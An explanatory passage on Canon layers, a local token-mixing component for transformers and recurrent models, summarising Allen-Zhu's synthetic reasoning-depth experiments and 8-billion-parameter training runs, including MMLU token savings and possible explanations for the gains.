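Without any positional encoding, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero on these tasks. Adding Canon layers raised its score to about that of a rotary model with Canon layers, and well above those of models that used ALiBi or limited attention heads to a fixed distance. The best results came from keeping rotary encoding on only a quarter of the dimensions. Much of the benefit of rotary encoding seems to come from helping the model find nearby tokens, which Canon layers can do instead.

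Saving one attention layer can't explain a two- to fourfold gain in depth. Allen-Zhu gives two reasons why better assembly of names in the first layer can't explain it either. Canon layers in just the first transformer layer recovered only a small part of the gain. In some runs, models also learned one-link questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, and differed only on longer chains.

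He attributes the gain to the way models learn difficult tasks, starting with one link, then two, then three. To learn the next step, the lower layers have to adjust along with the upper ones. If a researcher freezes a model that has learned $k-1$ links and trains new layers on top of it, the new layers fail to learn $k$ links, although they could in principle compute the answer. The frozen layers were not trained to keep details that only the next step needs, such as which name the question asked about.

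In a language model, those details have to be available at earlier tokens as well as in lower layers, so the training signal has to travel back along the text. Attention can carry it, but only once a head has learned which tokens to attend to. An untrained head at position 1,000 gives the preceding token a weight of about 0.001, which weakens the returning signal in proportion. A Canon layer provides a direct path whose strength doesn't depend on the length of the text. These are the signals that Wu and colleagues removed in myopic training, so Canon layers may make pre-caching easier to learn.

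A simpler account also fits the training curves. Every layer computes new features that neighbouring positions may be able to use immediately, so local mixing could help at every depth without any special effect on the training signal. Allen-Zhu adds that in models without positional encoding, every layer has to locate nearby tokens again. He also stresses that the gain is in efficiency, since an ordinary rotary model could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training time.

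### Canon layers at 8 billion parameters

Synthetic tasks exaggerate the effects they isolate, so results on natural text matter more. In an earlier test, rotary transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, showed no clear gain from Canon layers. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, dated December 2025, reports 64 training runs on one to two trillion tokens with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, including eight matched pairs of transformers with and without Canon layers. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst transformer run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them.

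Allen-Zhu measured the gain in training data by finding when the Canon model first matched the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model needed about 30% fewer tokens. The smaller Canon models needed 25% and 32% fewer in the one-trillion-token runs, and the smallest needed 37% fewer at two trillion. MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so a model can first reach the target score early by chance. The consistent reductions are therefore better evidence than any single figure.

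The Canon models also used rotary encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the ordinary models used it on all of them, so the results measure the combined effect of both changes. Part 4.1 makes it likely that Canon layers contribute most of the gain, but the large runs can't confirm this.

Allen-Zhu also added Canon layers to three recurrent architectures, all of which already had a short convolution that mixes nearby tokens. The table shows the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, after one trillion tokens.

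| Architecture | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +2.5 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Gated linear attention | +5.8 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +3.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Mamba-2 | −2.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 |

Part 4.2 concludes that Canon layers help most where an architecture does the least local mixing of its own. Gated linear attention accumulates information in its summary, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet have more elaborate update rules. With Canon layers, gated linear attention nearly matched Gated DeltaNet's training loss throughout, so the more elaborate rules may do little more than make the last few tokens easier to use. The gains from Canon layers clearly fit the paper's conclusion at 8 billion parameters, but not at every size. Mamba-2 gained more than Gated DeltaNet at 3 billion, and Gated DeltaNet gained more than the transformer at 1.3 billion.

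The large runs did not confirm the gain in reasoning depth. Allen-Zhu told the models when three people were born, matched each of them with a new person who shared their birth year, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Every model stayed within five points of that, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. This advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

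A model could answer this question by relay. At "Ann" in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", it could look up Ann's birth year and store it, and the final position could then read it from there. All the models could recall a directly stated birth year almost perfectly when there was no unrelated text, so the difficulty lies in combining the two steps. Because nearly all the models failed the two-step test, it can't show which design learns the skill faster, and the poor results are not evidence against Canon layers. Larger models may well learn the skill, but the two- to fourfold gain in depth has been shown only with synthetic training data.

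### What the gains imply about ordinary attention

Canon layers provide indirect evidence that ordinary transformers spend some of their attention on moving information between neighbouring tokens. If transformers did not need these transfers, adding a layer that does the same job with little compute would not help much. The smaller gains in some architectures that already mix information locally also support this, as does the reduced need for rotary encoding.

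Easier optimisation could produce many of the same gains. Canon layers give the training signal a short path from the first step, which may help models learn faster even if an ordinary model eventually solves the task without local transfers. The equal learning speed on one-link questions favours this explanation, because if Canon layers helped by taking over simple local copying, they should have sped up learning there too. A higher MMLU score is consistent with both explanations.

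In either case, the experiments compare the performance of models with and without Canon layers and do not measure which positions the heads of an ordinary model read. Adding a local path may also change what attention learns, so the heads of a Canon model are a poor guide to those of an ordinary one. The recall experiment is more specific, because a one-layer model gained the ability it would lack without a first hop. It shows that copying from the neighbouring token can replace a layer on that task, but a language model could still relay information differently in ordinary text.

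If models needed local transfers only to assemble words at an early stage, Canon layers in the first transformer layer alone should have provided most of the benefit. They provided little of it on the synthetic tasks, so local mixing can remain useful long after the first layers.
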